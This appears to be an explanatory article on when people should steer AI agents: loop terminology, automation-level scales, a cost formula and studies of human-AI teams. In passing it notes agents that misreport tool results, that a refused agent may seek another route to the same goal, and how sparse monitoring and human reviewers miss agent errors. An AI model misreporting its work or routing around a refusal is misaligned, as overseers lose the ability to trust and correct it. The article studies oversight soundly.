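# Human steering of AI agents: when a person and an agent should work together instead of the agent working alone

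## How an agent works through a task, and how a person can take part

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task of many steps and chooses the steps itself. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and uses software tools to search files, run code, browse the web and send messages. A person can give an agent a task and come back later for the result, or can steer the agent by changing its goal, plan or method while it works. Steering takes time and attention, so it makes sense only when the steered agent does better than either the agent or the person would alone, even after accounting for the person's time. Which tasks these are depends on how good agents are, and agents have been improving quickly.

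*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University survey of workers and AI experts, defines an agent as a program, excluding robots, that can perform tasks for a user "by designing its workflow and utilizing available software tools". Designing its own workflow makes an agent different from an ordinary script, which follows steps that a programmer wrote down. An agent makes up its steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that testing before release therefore cannot cover every sequence of actions, so someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is running.

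### From the instruction to the stop

A run is one agent's work on one task, from the first instruction to the final result. Suppose a company sells monthly subscriptions, and a bug in its billing code charges customers who upgrade mid-month the full price of both plans. An engineer describes the double charge to a coding agent in one sentence and asks it to find the cause and fix it.

The model receives her instruction along with other text, such as a description of the available tools and the company's rules for its code. It then writes a plan to find the code that computes the charge, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, run the tests and submit the change. Some agents show the plan and wait before starting, while others start at once.

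The agent then makes its first tool call, a single action taken through a tool. The model usually just writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs, for example a search for the word "upgrade" in the billing folder. Ordinary software around the model reads that text and performs the search. Because proposing the action and performing it are separate steps, the software can hold the call until a person approves it.

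The result comes back as text, in this case a list of files. The model reads it along with everything that came before and chooses the next step. The plan may change at this point. If the agent's test does not reproduce the double charge, the cause must be somewhere else, so the agent starts to look at how the code handles dates. A run can repeat this loop a few times or hundreds of times. It stops when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call, when it reaches a limit on time or spending, or when a person halts it.

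Each step builds on the results of earlier steps, including wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues describe models that call tools that do not exist, pass the wrong inputs to real tools, or misreport what a tool returned, and these errors affect the rest of the plan. If the billing agent misreads a test report early on, it can spend an hour on otherwise careful work based on that mistake.

### Where a person can enter

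The engineer can first steer the agent when she sets the goal. "Fix the double charge" leaves open whether an upgrading customer should pay for each plan by the day or just pay the difference, and whether people who overpaid last month get their money back. She can then edit the plan by removing a step, changing the order or adding a limit, such as leaving the tax code alone. According to Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, people make most of the decisions about what to do in a typical session, and the agent makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

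A plan is easy to edit because the agent hasn't acted on it yet, but it is only a forecast of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. That trust would have misled a developer in the billing run, an ordinary case in which one test result led the agent to a different part of the code.

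During the run, the agent may ask the person for approval or clarification. Approval is a yes or no to an action the agent has proposed but not yet taken, such as running a script on the live customer database. In a clarification request, the agent stops to ask a question. For example, it may ask the engineer whether to round a part-month charge up or down if it can't tell from the files.

The person can also step in without waiting for the agent to ask a question. She can send a correction ("the price list is right, look at the dates") and let the run continue. The model takes in new text only between steps, so a correction changes what comes next but cannot undo a tool call that has already run. She can also interrupt, which stops the run, or take over by writing the rounding function herself and then handing the task back. The agent then has to read the changed files before it continues,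 or it will work from an outdated version of the code.

When the agent has finished, she can review its work by reading the changed lines and trying the new code on old invoices. But review alone is a weak check. Mitchell and colleagues argue that inspecting the output does not reveal how often AI systems err or in what patterns. They also report that developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual pieces of a program. Review also comes too late to stop anything that was sent outside the company during the run, such as an email to customers.

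It is easy to lump all of these acts together as human oversight, a term that Mitchell and colleagues use for every mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. But they do different things to a run:

- Steering changes the goal, plan or method while the run continues.
- Approval lets the agent go on where it was already going. A refusal blocks one action and leaves the goal as it was, so the agent may well look for another route to the same end.
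- Interruption halts the run, and becomes steering only if new directions follow.
- Takeover changes the work itself, whether or not the person tells the agent anything.
- Review judges what the run has produced. If the engineer sends the work back with comments, she has in effect given the instruction for another run.

In practice, people mix refusals and corrections. "No, use the test database instead" is both. But a product with only approve and deny buttons lets the person veto an action without letting them steer the agent. Evidence about veto-only products is weak evidence about products that allow steering, and vice versa.

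### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the agent cannot continue past certain points without her. For example, the billing agent may edit code freely but needs her agreement before the change goes live. She is on the loop when the agent works by itself while she watches and can stop it. She is out of the loop when the agent works without her watching, or when she could not act in time even if she were watching.

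Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation it meant an operator who prevents an automated system from doing unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons it meant a person who authorises consequential actions. In machine learning it meant people whose labels and feedback train a model. The user of an agent now does all three jobs, often without noticing. The engineer watches for damage and authorises the release, and her corrections may become training data for a later model. She also has her own work to do, and Mitchell and colleagues emphasise this double role of user and overseer.

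Writers disagree about how much of a run a person must be involved in to be "in the loop". GitLab's *Earn autonomy with evidence*, guidance from a company that sells software-development tools, uses the term for a person who reviews each step, and "on the loop" for a person who monitors the whole run and steps in on exceptions. An engineer who approves only the final release is hardly in the loop by that definition, though she is by looser ones. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little until someone specifies at which points the agent must wait for a person.

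"On the loop" can also cover very light supervision. Mint reports that in August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it was executed. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and about 50 of those went to people. Those people were on the loop because they could step in, but they saw only what the software selected.

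In research on automation, "out of the loop" also describes a state of mind. A person with the power to approve a system's actions may still lose track of what it is doing because she has slipped from taking part to passively receiving information. Mitchell and colleagues call this a loss of situation awareness, the perception and understanding of what is going on around the task.

### Three scales for dividing the work

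Researchers have tried to quantify how much of a task a machine does and how much a person does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It separates four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out), each of which can be automated to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

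*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks that make up research and development at a leading AI company. The list is modelled on O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. The paper gives each whole task a single rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research. In accounts of that work, such as Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the number follows the letters AL, for "Automation Level".

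| Level | Epoch AI's label | The AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | Does the work much as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | "large chunks under close human direction" | "makes calls and stitches things together" |
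| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task, "end to end from a high-level ask" | "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI concedes that such ratings are quite subjective. The top level is also less settled than it looks. Epoch AI's wording allows "little or no human involvement", whereas AL5 in Mint's account of Anthropic's index has no human in the loop at all. A task that ends with an engineer glancing at a summary could reach AL5 under Epoch AI's wording and fall short under Anthropic's. (Anthropic placed 26% of its research work at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5.)

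Shao and colleagues' Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction, starting from the person. At H1 the agent handles the task entirely on its own. At H2 it needs minimal human input to do its best work. H3 is an equal partnership, "outperforming either alone". At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is no better than a lower one, since different tasks suit different levels. But anyone who puts a task at H3 is predicting that the pair will outperform both the person and the agent working alone, and only measurement can show whether it does.

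Later work has used the scale in other ways, and the same level can now mean different things. In the 2025 survey, workers rated how much collaboration a task would need, and AI experts rated what current systems could manage. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, relabels the levels A1 to A5 and turns each into settings for a run: the instructions the agent receives, the channels the person can use, the events that trigger contact and the person's authority over actions. Researchers can then run the same task at several levels to isolate what the person's participation adds. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the scale to describe what people did in chatbot conversations, where H4 means that the human leads and the AI assists. The level a task needs, the level the software permits and the level the user adopts can all differ.

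### One billing fault at four levels

Fixing the double charge involves several decisions. Someone has to say what the correct charge is, find the cause, choose how to change the code, judge whether the change is good enough, and release it to the live system. The levels differ in who makes each decision.

At AL1 the engineer makes all of them, so there is no run to steer. She finds the faulty function and rewrites it. Along the way she asks a chatbot how a date function treats months of different lengths, and has it tidy her note to the finance department. Without the chatbot she would finish a little later.

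At AL3 the engineer decides what the large pieces of work are, and the agent does them, deciding how to write the code within each one. She asks it for a test that reproduces the fault. It writes the test and reports two possible causes, and she picks the one that fits customers' complaints. She decides that customers will pay for each plan by the day and asks for a new version of the function. The agent's draft rounds up every part-month charge, so she takes over and rewrites those lines. Then she gives the task back for more tests, fits the parts together and releases the change.

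At AL4 she makes a single request for a change that charges upgrading customers by the day, which the agent should prepare for her approval. The agent traces the cause, chooses the design, writes the code and tests, and works through the failures by itself. She checks in from time to time, tells it to leave the code that handles tax alone when she sees it starting to rewrite it, and later answers a question about rounding. At the end she reads the change and approves its release. She still sets the goal and accepts the result, but the agent now decides between possible causes and fits the parts together. The agent may have written nearly all the code at AL3 as well, so the share of code it writes is a poor guide to the level.

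If she had sent her request and heard nothing until the finished change arrived, the run would match the top level of another scale, from *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of which occupational tasks people can hand to the agents publicly available in October 2026. The index reserves that level for tasks that an agent can complete end to end as well as a competent worker would. The person doesn't steer the agent during such a run, but still assigns the task, then reviews and accepts the result.

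At AL5, in the strict sense of Anthropic's index, an agent that monitors invoices finds the fault without anyone reporting it. It notices that totals do not match the price list and decides to fix the mismatch. It works out what customers should have paid, changes the code, tests it and releases it to the live system. The agent can apply the company's written rule for mid-month upgrades if there is one. Otherwise, it has in effect set a rule itself, and the engineer may learn of it from a log. Her decisions all came earlier, when she or a colleague gave the agent standing access to the billing system and chose what it was allowed to do there.

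## What the joint zone is, and when a person and an agent together beat either alone

The engineer could have fixed the double charge at any of the four levels and sent her customers the same correct invoice. The levels differ in how likely she is to get that invoice right, and in how many of her hours it takes. The joint zone is the set of tasks on which steering is worth the person's time. A task belongs to it when three conditions hold:

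1. The pair beats both the person working alone and the agent working alone, after subtracting the cost of the person's time.
2. The person has an ability, some information or an authority that the agent lacks.
3. The person can see where the run is going and can change its course in time.

The gain comes from the second condition. For example, the engineer may know what the sales team promised customers about mid-month upgrades when no file records it. The third condition can fail even while someone is watching, since, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long runs, cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that raised no alarm.

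The first condition can mostly be checked with measurement and arithmetic. The pair has to do better than both the person alone and the agent alone, and people often get this wrong because they check only one of the two.

### Helping the person is not enough

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for several tasks. Participants saw a case along with an AI system's prediction, then gave their own answer. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was still below the 73% that the AI got alone. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%.

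Vaccaro and colleagues call the hotel result human augmentation, meaning that people did better with the AI than without it. The bird result shows complementarity, which they call synergy, because the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Augmentation is a reasonable goal when law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to the AI. Otherwise, a company that measures only augmentation may be paying people to make the AI's answers worse.

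Even complementarity, as researchers usually measure it, isn't quite the same as the first condition, because most experiments compare the quality of the answers and ignore the hours spent on them. A pair can give slightly better answers than the agent alone but take more of the person's time than the improvement justifies. Working with an agent can also be worthwhile when the answers are slightly worse than the person's own, because it frees most of her day.

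### Pricing the person's time

A simple rule puts quality and time on one scale:

net value = pV − (1 − p)L − wt

Here p is the chance that the task succeeds, V is the value of success, L is the loss from failure, w is the cost of an hour of the person's time, and t is the number of hours she spends. Those hours should include all her work on the task: writing the instruction, answering questions, reading the plan, correcting the agent and reviewing the result.

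Suppose a correct billing fix is worth $400, a faulty one costs $200 to clean up, and the engineer's time costs $100 an hour. These and the other numbers in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of success | Hours of her time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 90% | 3 | $40 |
| First agent, alone | 60% | 0.1 | $150 |
| First agent, steered | 85% | 0.5 | $260 |
| Better agent, alone | 95% | 0.1 | $360 |
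| Better agent, steered | 96% | 0.5 | $326 |
| Weak agent, alone | 10% | 0.1 | −$150 |
| Weak agent, steered | 50% | 3.5 | −$250 |

With the first agent, the task is in the joint zone. Steering raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points for 24 more minutes of the engineer's work. The expected net value is $260 with steering, compared with $150 for the agent alone and $40 for the engineer alone. The steered agent is slightly less likely to succeed than the engineer working alone (85% against 90%), but it is the better choice because she spends half an hour instead of three hours. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this.

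With the better agent, the task has passed the upper edge, the point above which the person's involvement costs more than it adds. Steering still improves the work, but only by one percentage point, which is worth $6 here and costs $40 of her time. In general, steering beats leaving the agent alone when

(gain in the chance of success) × (V + L) > w × (extra hours)

A task can therefore move back into the joint zone without any change in the agent. Steering the better agent would be worthwhile if the engineer's time cost less than $15 an hour, or if failure cost more than $3,600, perhaps because a bad fix would overcharge thousands of customers at once. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth including people if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even where an AI system is more accurate and cheaper on average. Once failure costs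 more than $8,350, however, even the steered agent loses money on average, so the engineer should not attempt the fix in any of these ways if leaving the fault alone would cost nothing.

Higher stakes do not always favour steering, either. With the first agent, the engineer is five percentage points more reliable working alone. If success were worth $4,000 and failure cost more than $1,000, that advantage would justify her spending three hours on the job herself. So "keep a person involved when the stakes are high" is incomplete advice, because it could mean either steering the agent or not using it at all. The right choice depends on how good the steered agent is compared with the person.

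The weak agent is below the lower edge, the point below which the person does better working alone. The engineer would have to steer it for three and a half hours to reach a 50% chance of success, and she could finish the job herself in three. But the lower edge also depends on her. If she could steer the agent to the same 50% chance in less than 36 minutes, working with it would beat her $40 from working alone.

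In practice, p is hard to know. A team would need several thousand runs of each kind to tell a 95% success rate from a 96% one with reasonable confidence, and few teams repeat comparable tasks that often. So near the upper edge, the decision usually rests on a guess about how much steering helps. The rule also leaves out the cost of running the agent and the value lost while waiting for it. Either can be subtracted as a further term.

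Researchers have used rules of this kind for years, mostly for systems that give one answer at a time. In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), a system can predict on its own or pay a fixed cost to consult a person first. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study a person who either accepts an AI system's recommendation or solves the problem herself. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one carries a penalty, and solving the problem costs effort. The person should accept the recommendation when the AI's chance of being right is at least

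(her own accuracy) − (cost of her effort) ÷ (1 + penalty for a mistake)

Converted to this scale, the billing figures give a threshold of about 42%. If the only options are the engineer alone or the agent alone, the agent is the better choice when its success rate is above that threshold. The engineer would be right 90% of the time, but her work is much more expensive.

Bansal and colleagues also argue that the most accurate AI system is not always the best partner. Improvements to the AI help the team only in cases where the person relies on it, because she solves the others herself. They tested this with a simulated person and classifiers retrained to maximise the value of the team's decisions instead of the classifiers' own accuracy. On data for predicting deaths in hospital, retraining made the system 0.4 percentage points less accurate but raised the team's expected score from 0.694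 to 0.760. However, the expected score rises with the AI's confidence in the right answer. When they counted only whether decisions were right or wrong, retraining lowered the score from 0.800 to 0.765. The argument is sound in theory, but the experiments support only part of it.

Reviewing and redoing an AI model's work can use up most of the time the model saves. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, estimates how long a task takes when an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and redoes the task if the draft falls short. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, examines the figures. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times as fast as the expert, and graders preferred the draft to the expert's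 own work 39% of the time. Including the time for review and redone work, the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as she would without the model, or 1.39 times as fast if she keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

Later models fail less often, which raises those figures. But if a person spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft, even a perfect and instant model cannot make the process more than about 3.7 times as fast. The estimates assume that the expert redoes a failed draft from scratch, which probably understates the gain, and that her review never misses a mistake, which overstates it.

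An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of a person's time it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### When the AI knows what the person already knows

The net-value rule takes the steered agent's chance of success as given. Explaining that chance requires considering what each partner knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical model in which an AI system's help can improve a person's decision or leave the person worse off than with no help, and in which the AI should sometimes decide alone.

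Suppose the engineer has to estimate how much the company owes the customers it overcharged. She has her own estimate, an AI system gives her a second one, and she settles on a final figure. The penalty for a mistake is the square of the error, so large errors count much more than small ones. Both estimates draw on small independent clues, such as entries in the payment log or customer complaints. The more clues an estimate uses, the more precise it is. The AI's capability here means the precision of its estimate.

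The other important quantity is overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI draws on 100 clues and the engineer already has 67 of them, the overlap is 67%. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work. If a better AI gathers more clues from the same accessible pool, its capability rises but the overlap stays roughly constant, because the person already has about the same share of the new clues as of the old ones.

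Low overlap between the evidence a person uses and the evidence an agent uses can be very valuable. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If we know only that one of them flagged a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both flagged the patient and they relied on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%. The two flags together might therefore justify treatment when one alone would not.

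A perfectly rational person would know which clues the two estimates share and would count each clue once. In the model, the AI's help could never harm her, and she would always do better than the AI alone. Every failure of the pair therefore comes from how people use the AI's estimate. The benefit of assistance equals the value of the new information minus a penalty for using it badly, so assistance does harm when the penalty is larger than that value.

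Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it partly rests on the same clues as the person's own estimate. Suppose the engineer and the AI both read a payment log that is missing a day's entries. Both estimates are too low, and she takes their agreement as confirmation.

Write h for the precision of the person's estimate, a for the precision of the AI's, b for the precision of the background knowledge that both start with, and λ for the overlap. The expected squared errors are:

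- person alone: 1 / (b + h)
- AI alone: 1 / (b + a)
- person with AI, under correlation neglect: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = b + h + a

The first part of the last expression is the error she would make if the two estimates really were independent. The second part is the extra error due to overlap, which is zero when λ is zero.

Comparing the first and third expressions shows when assistance helps. It reduces the person's error only if

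a > (b + h)(2λ − 1)

If less than half of what the AI knows is already familiar to her, the right-hand side is negative, and even a weak AI helps. If more than half is familiar, the AI has to be good enough before it does any good. Comparing the second and third expressions gives the point at which the AI should work alone:

a > [h − 2λb + √((h − 2λb)² + 8λh(b + h))] / 4λ

The pair can beat both partners only if the AI reaches the first threshold before the second, which requires an overlap below ½ + h / 2(b + h). When the background knowledge and the person's estimate are equally precise (b = h = 1), that limit is 75%. The thresholds then give three patterns:

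| Overlap | Weak AI | Stronger AI | Strongest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | The pair is best from the start | The pair stays best until a = 1.55 | AI alone is best |
| Intermediate (67%) | Help makes the person worse until a = 0.68 | The pair is best from 0.68 to 1.10 | AI alone is best |
| High (85%) | Help makes the person worse, so she should work alone until a = 1 | The pair is never best | AI alone is best as soon as it is better than the person |

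At 85% overlap, seeing the estimate of an AI half as precise as the person raises her expected error from 0.50 to about 0.54, even though the estimate contains some information she lacks. At 67% overlap, the pair does better than either alone, but only in a narrow zone. A modest improvement in the AI could therefore move a field from the point where the AI's help is harmful, through the point where it is useful, to the point where the person should let the AI work alone.

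Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI systems improve and people don't learn to use them better. That conclusion is too strong even under the model's own assumptions. The AI can't access some clues, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside, and the clues it can access limit its precision. If that limit is below the second threshold, the AI never becomes good enough to work alone. On the other hand, the model leaves out the cost of the person's time. Including it would shrink the range in which the pair is best, and in some fields would remove it.

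The model is about a person who receives one recommendation and makes one decision. An agent working on the billing fault breaks several of its assumptions:

- The agent acts many times, and its later findings build on its earlier ones, mistakes included, so they are not a fresh set of clues.
- Information also flows from the person to the agent. Once the engineer has told it that the price list is right, its later reports partly repeat what she said. Overlap rises during the run, and she may hear her own opinion back and take it for confirmation.
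- The agent can search for more information. If it opens a database that it had not read before, the pool of clues changes, and with it the overlap that the model treats as stable.
- The person in the model knows exactly how precise the AI is and sees its whole estimate. The engineer has only a rough idea of how reliable the agent is on this task, and she sees only part of what it has done.
- Someone always makes the final decision before anything happens. An agent may send an email or change a customer's balance before the person has formed a view.

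The thresholds therefore can't be used to decide when to steer a coding agent. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to later research, so the numbers in the table are only illustrations, even for simple recommendations. But the argument behind them should also apply to agents. A person who has read only the files the agent has read has little to contribute, and she would also have trouble noticing an error in them.

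### What experiments found before today's agents

Vaccaro and colleagues collected the largest body of evidence on whether a person and an AI together beat either alone. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments and 370 results. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. The experiments predate today's agents, so they provide little evidence about directing a system that plans and acts for itself.

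The review reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity on average.

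The averages cover very different results. The strongest dividing line was which partner was better alone:

| Experiments in which | Pair compared with the better partner alone (g) |
|---|---|
| the person alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| the AI alone beat the person alone | −0.54 |
| people chose among fixed options | −0.27 |
| people created something, such as a text or an image | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

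Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are worse at it override the AI when they shouldn't. This would explain the hotel review and bird results, though the review did not test the explanation directly. It would also be a problem for steering as agents improve, because an engineer who could not have fixed the billing code herself may struggle to tell a good correction from a harmful one.

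The data support the finding that pairs did better on creative tasks than on decisions, but they don't establish that pairs beat either partner alone at creative work. The average gain on creative tasks was positive, but it rested on only 34 results, and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, which includes zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the review, overstates this evidence by saying that pairs were often better than either partner at many creative tasks.

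The overall result has other limits as evidence about working together. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people supervising AI systems, notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction when it was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The review also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI system could not do without the other, and those may be the tasks where a pair is most useful. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving separate parts of the task to the person and the AI, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to show a real benefit.

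Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reexamined the same 74 studies and found that a typical one consisted of a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. In the 10 studies that gave feedback, the pair tended to slightly outperform the better partner alone (0.12), while in the others it tended to do worse (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero.

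The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), and explanations with feedback with a gain of 0.30, though the second figure comes from 24 results and is uncertain. Explanations are perhaps more useful to someone who has seen which ones turned out to be wrong. But none of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about the experiments with feedback may explain the difference. People who use the same agent every day do get some feedback. The engineer finds out within minutes whether her tests pass, but she may wait a month to hear from an overcharged customer.

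Newer AI systems have not changed the basic pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI and had 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

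That second comparison rests on only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten included a test of the AI working alone. The rest measure whether generative AI helps people, so they can't show whether people help the AI. In this newer set, pairs that divided the work did better than pairs that did not, but the analysis can't establish that dividing the work was the cause. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures for the update. People checked 30 papers at each stage, which Vaccaro and colleagues call a sanity check. The update accepts only peer-reviewed work, so it is unlikely to cover the newest agents.

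### A maze that controls who has the advantage

Both reviews compare different experiments, so they cannot isolate what the person contributes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a task for *Who Takes the Lead?* that let them set the person's advantage. A language model and a person each control a figure in the same 25-cell maze. Only one figure can move per turn, and the team succeeds when either figure reaches the target. The model is given the whole map, and each turn it either moves its own figure or hands the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The person sees only the nearby part of the maze and can ignore any suggestion.

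The starting positions determine who should move. In some games the model's figure is five steps from the target and the person's is seven, in others the distances are reversed, and in the rest both are five steps away. The prompt doesn't give these distances, so the model has to work them out from the map. Li and colleagues first tested four models alone on 50 mazes with a limit of ten turns, and then had them play 480 games with people.

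| Model | Mazes finished alone | First turn given to the person: model closer | First turn given to the person: equal | First turn given to the person: person closer | Games the team finished: person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% | 45% |

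The three models that could solve the maze alone used the person when she had the shorter route and almost never otherwise. Command R, an older and much weaker model, gave her the first turn in 42.5% of the games where she had the shorter route and in 42.5% of all other games combined. GPT 5.6 Sol gave her the first turn in only 27.5% of its games overall. Judging collaboration by how often the agent turns to the person would therefore wrongly favor Command R over GPT 5.6 Sol.

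In the games, a pair also beat an agent alone when the person started closer. The model's own figure would have needed at least seven moves, but teams with Qwen 3.8 27B took 5.18 turns on average and teams with GPT 5.6 Sol took 5.45. These teams did better because they combined the person's position with the model's map. When the model started closer or the routes were equal, the person had nothing to add, and the strong models were right to leave the person out. Command A+ usually handed over at the right moment but gave worse directions afterwards, and its teams failed in one game out of eight.

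These results come from a very small study. The four people who played had also written the paper, and each combination of model and starting position had only 40 games. The true rate behind GPT 5.6 Sol's 82.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 100%. Li and colleagues describe the link between a model's ability and its choices as an association, and four models are too few to show much more than that. They tested the models alone but not the people alone, so the games cannot show that a person and a model together beat either alone.

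The maze also reverses the usual roles. The agent decides when the person acts and suggests where she should go, whereas an engineer who steers a coding agent gives the directions. A turn also counts the same whoever takes it. In the games where the person started closer, she made nearly all the moves in teams with the two best models, and she had to be available throughout. Her help saved a little under two turns per game. Under the net-value rule, the task is in the joint zone only if that saving is worth more than the time she spent at the screen.

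## Which decisions go to the person and which to the agent

In the maze, the experimenters gave the person an advantage by placing her figure closer to the target. In real work, no one arranges that advantage. The engineer with the billing fault knows some things the agent doesn't, but she is slower or less accurate than the agent at some tasks, and a run may involve dozens of decisions. Steering helps only if she spends her time on the decisions where she has something to add.

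### Three grounds for turning to the person

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, describe a system in which the agent runs the task and calls on the person when it needs her, much as it would call a search tool. The agent splits the task into smaller and smaller subtasks. For each one it decides whether to act itself or to turn to the person, and it turns to her on one of three grounds:

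- Capability: she can do something that the agent does badly or not at all, such as make a complex judgement, think of something original or act in the physical world.
- Information: she has specialist knowledge, private facts or preferences that the agent can't get at.
- Authority: the decision needs her permission, or needs her to take responsibility for it, because of safety, privacy or ethics.

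The agent learns what the person can offer from a questionnaire she fills in beforehand, so it repeats any mistakes she makes about her own abilities. If she overrates her knowledge of tax law, the agent will ask her tax questions and rely on her answers. She also has no say in anything the agent decides not to ask about.

Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to test the system on 32 people. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. Each person did one 15-minute task with this system and another with a chatbot that left the person to divide the work. When planning trips, the agent asked people to clarify their preferences, trade cost against comfort, and choose among itineraries that met all the requirements. Tang and colleagues report better performance with their system, and less effort for the person on the kind of task AI excels at. But the experiment switched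 all three grounds on or off together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

Some work clearly has to go to the person. For example, only the engineer can phone the sales team, and only she knows her password. It is harder to assign decisions that seem to belong to the person but perhaps don't.

An agent can infer some preferences from old files. If it needs to know how the company rounds part-month charges, it can read ten thousand past invoices and see that all of them round down. The engineer knows nothing about rounding that the invoices don't show, so asking her wastes her time. But the same invoices also show customers paying the full price of two plans, which is the fault she wants fixed. An agent that treated past practice as policy would conclude that the double charging was intended. The engineer's advantage is that she knows which old patterns were deliberate, and files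 often don't show this.

Old files also don't help with preferences that have since changed or that nobody has formed yet. A traveller's past bookings may show that she always takes the cheapest flight, but she has never travelled with a father who can't manage a change of planes. She may not know what a direct flight is worth to her until she sees the price. The questions about cost and comfort in the trip-planning task were of this kind. The agent doesn't have to leave every preference to the person, though. It may infer one from the record when the record is consistent, nothing relevant has changed and a wrong guess is easy to reverse, provided that it tells the person what it assumed.

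Of the reasons for giving a decision to the person or the agent, capability is the most likely to change within a year. Research taste, the sense of which problems matter and which approaches will lead nowhere, is often given as an example of something people still do better. Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the step a person had chosen. According to the news site gentic.news, which summarises Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the best model's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

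If that is right, a researcher who always overrules the model now makes the worse choice in 64% of cases, ignoring ties. She can still improve on the model's choices by overruling it only when her own step is more likely to be better, but she has to recognise those cases when they come up, and the comparison doesn't measure whether researchers can. The result also depends on how Anthropic judged which step was better and on which sessions it used. If many of those sessions had gone wrong, the model was being compared with weak human choices.

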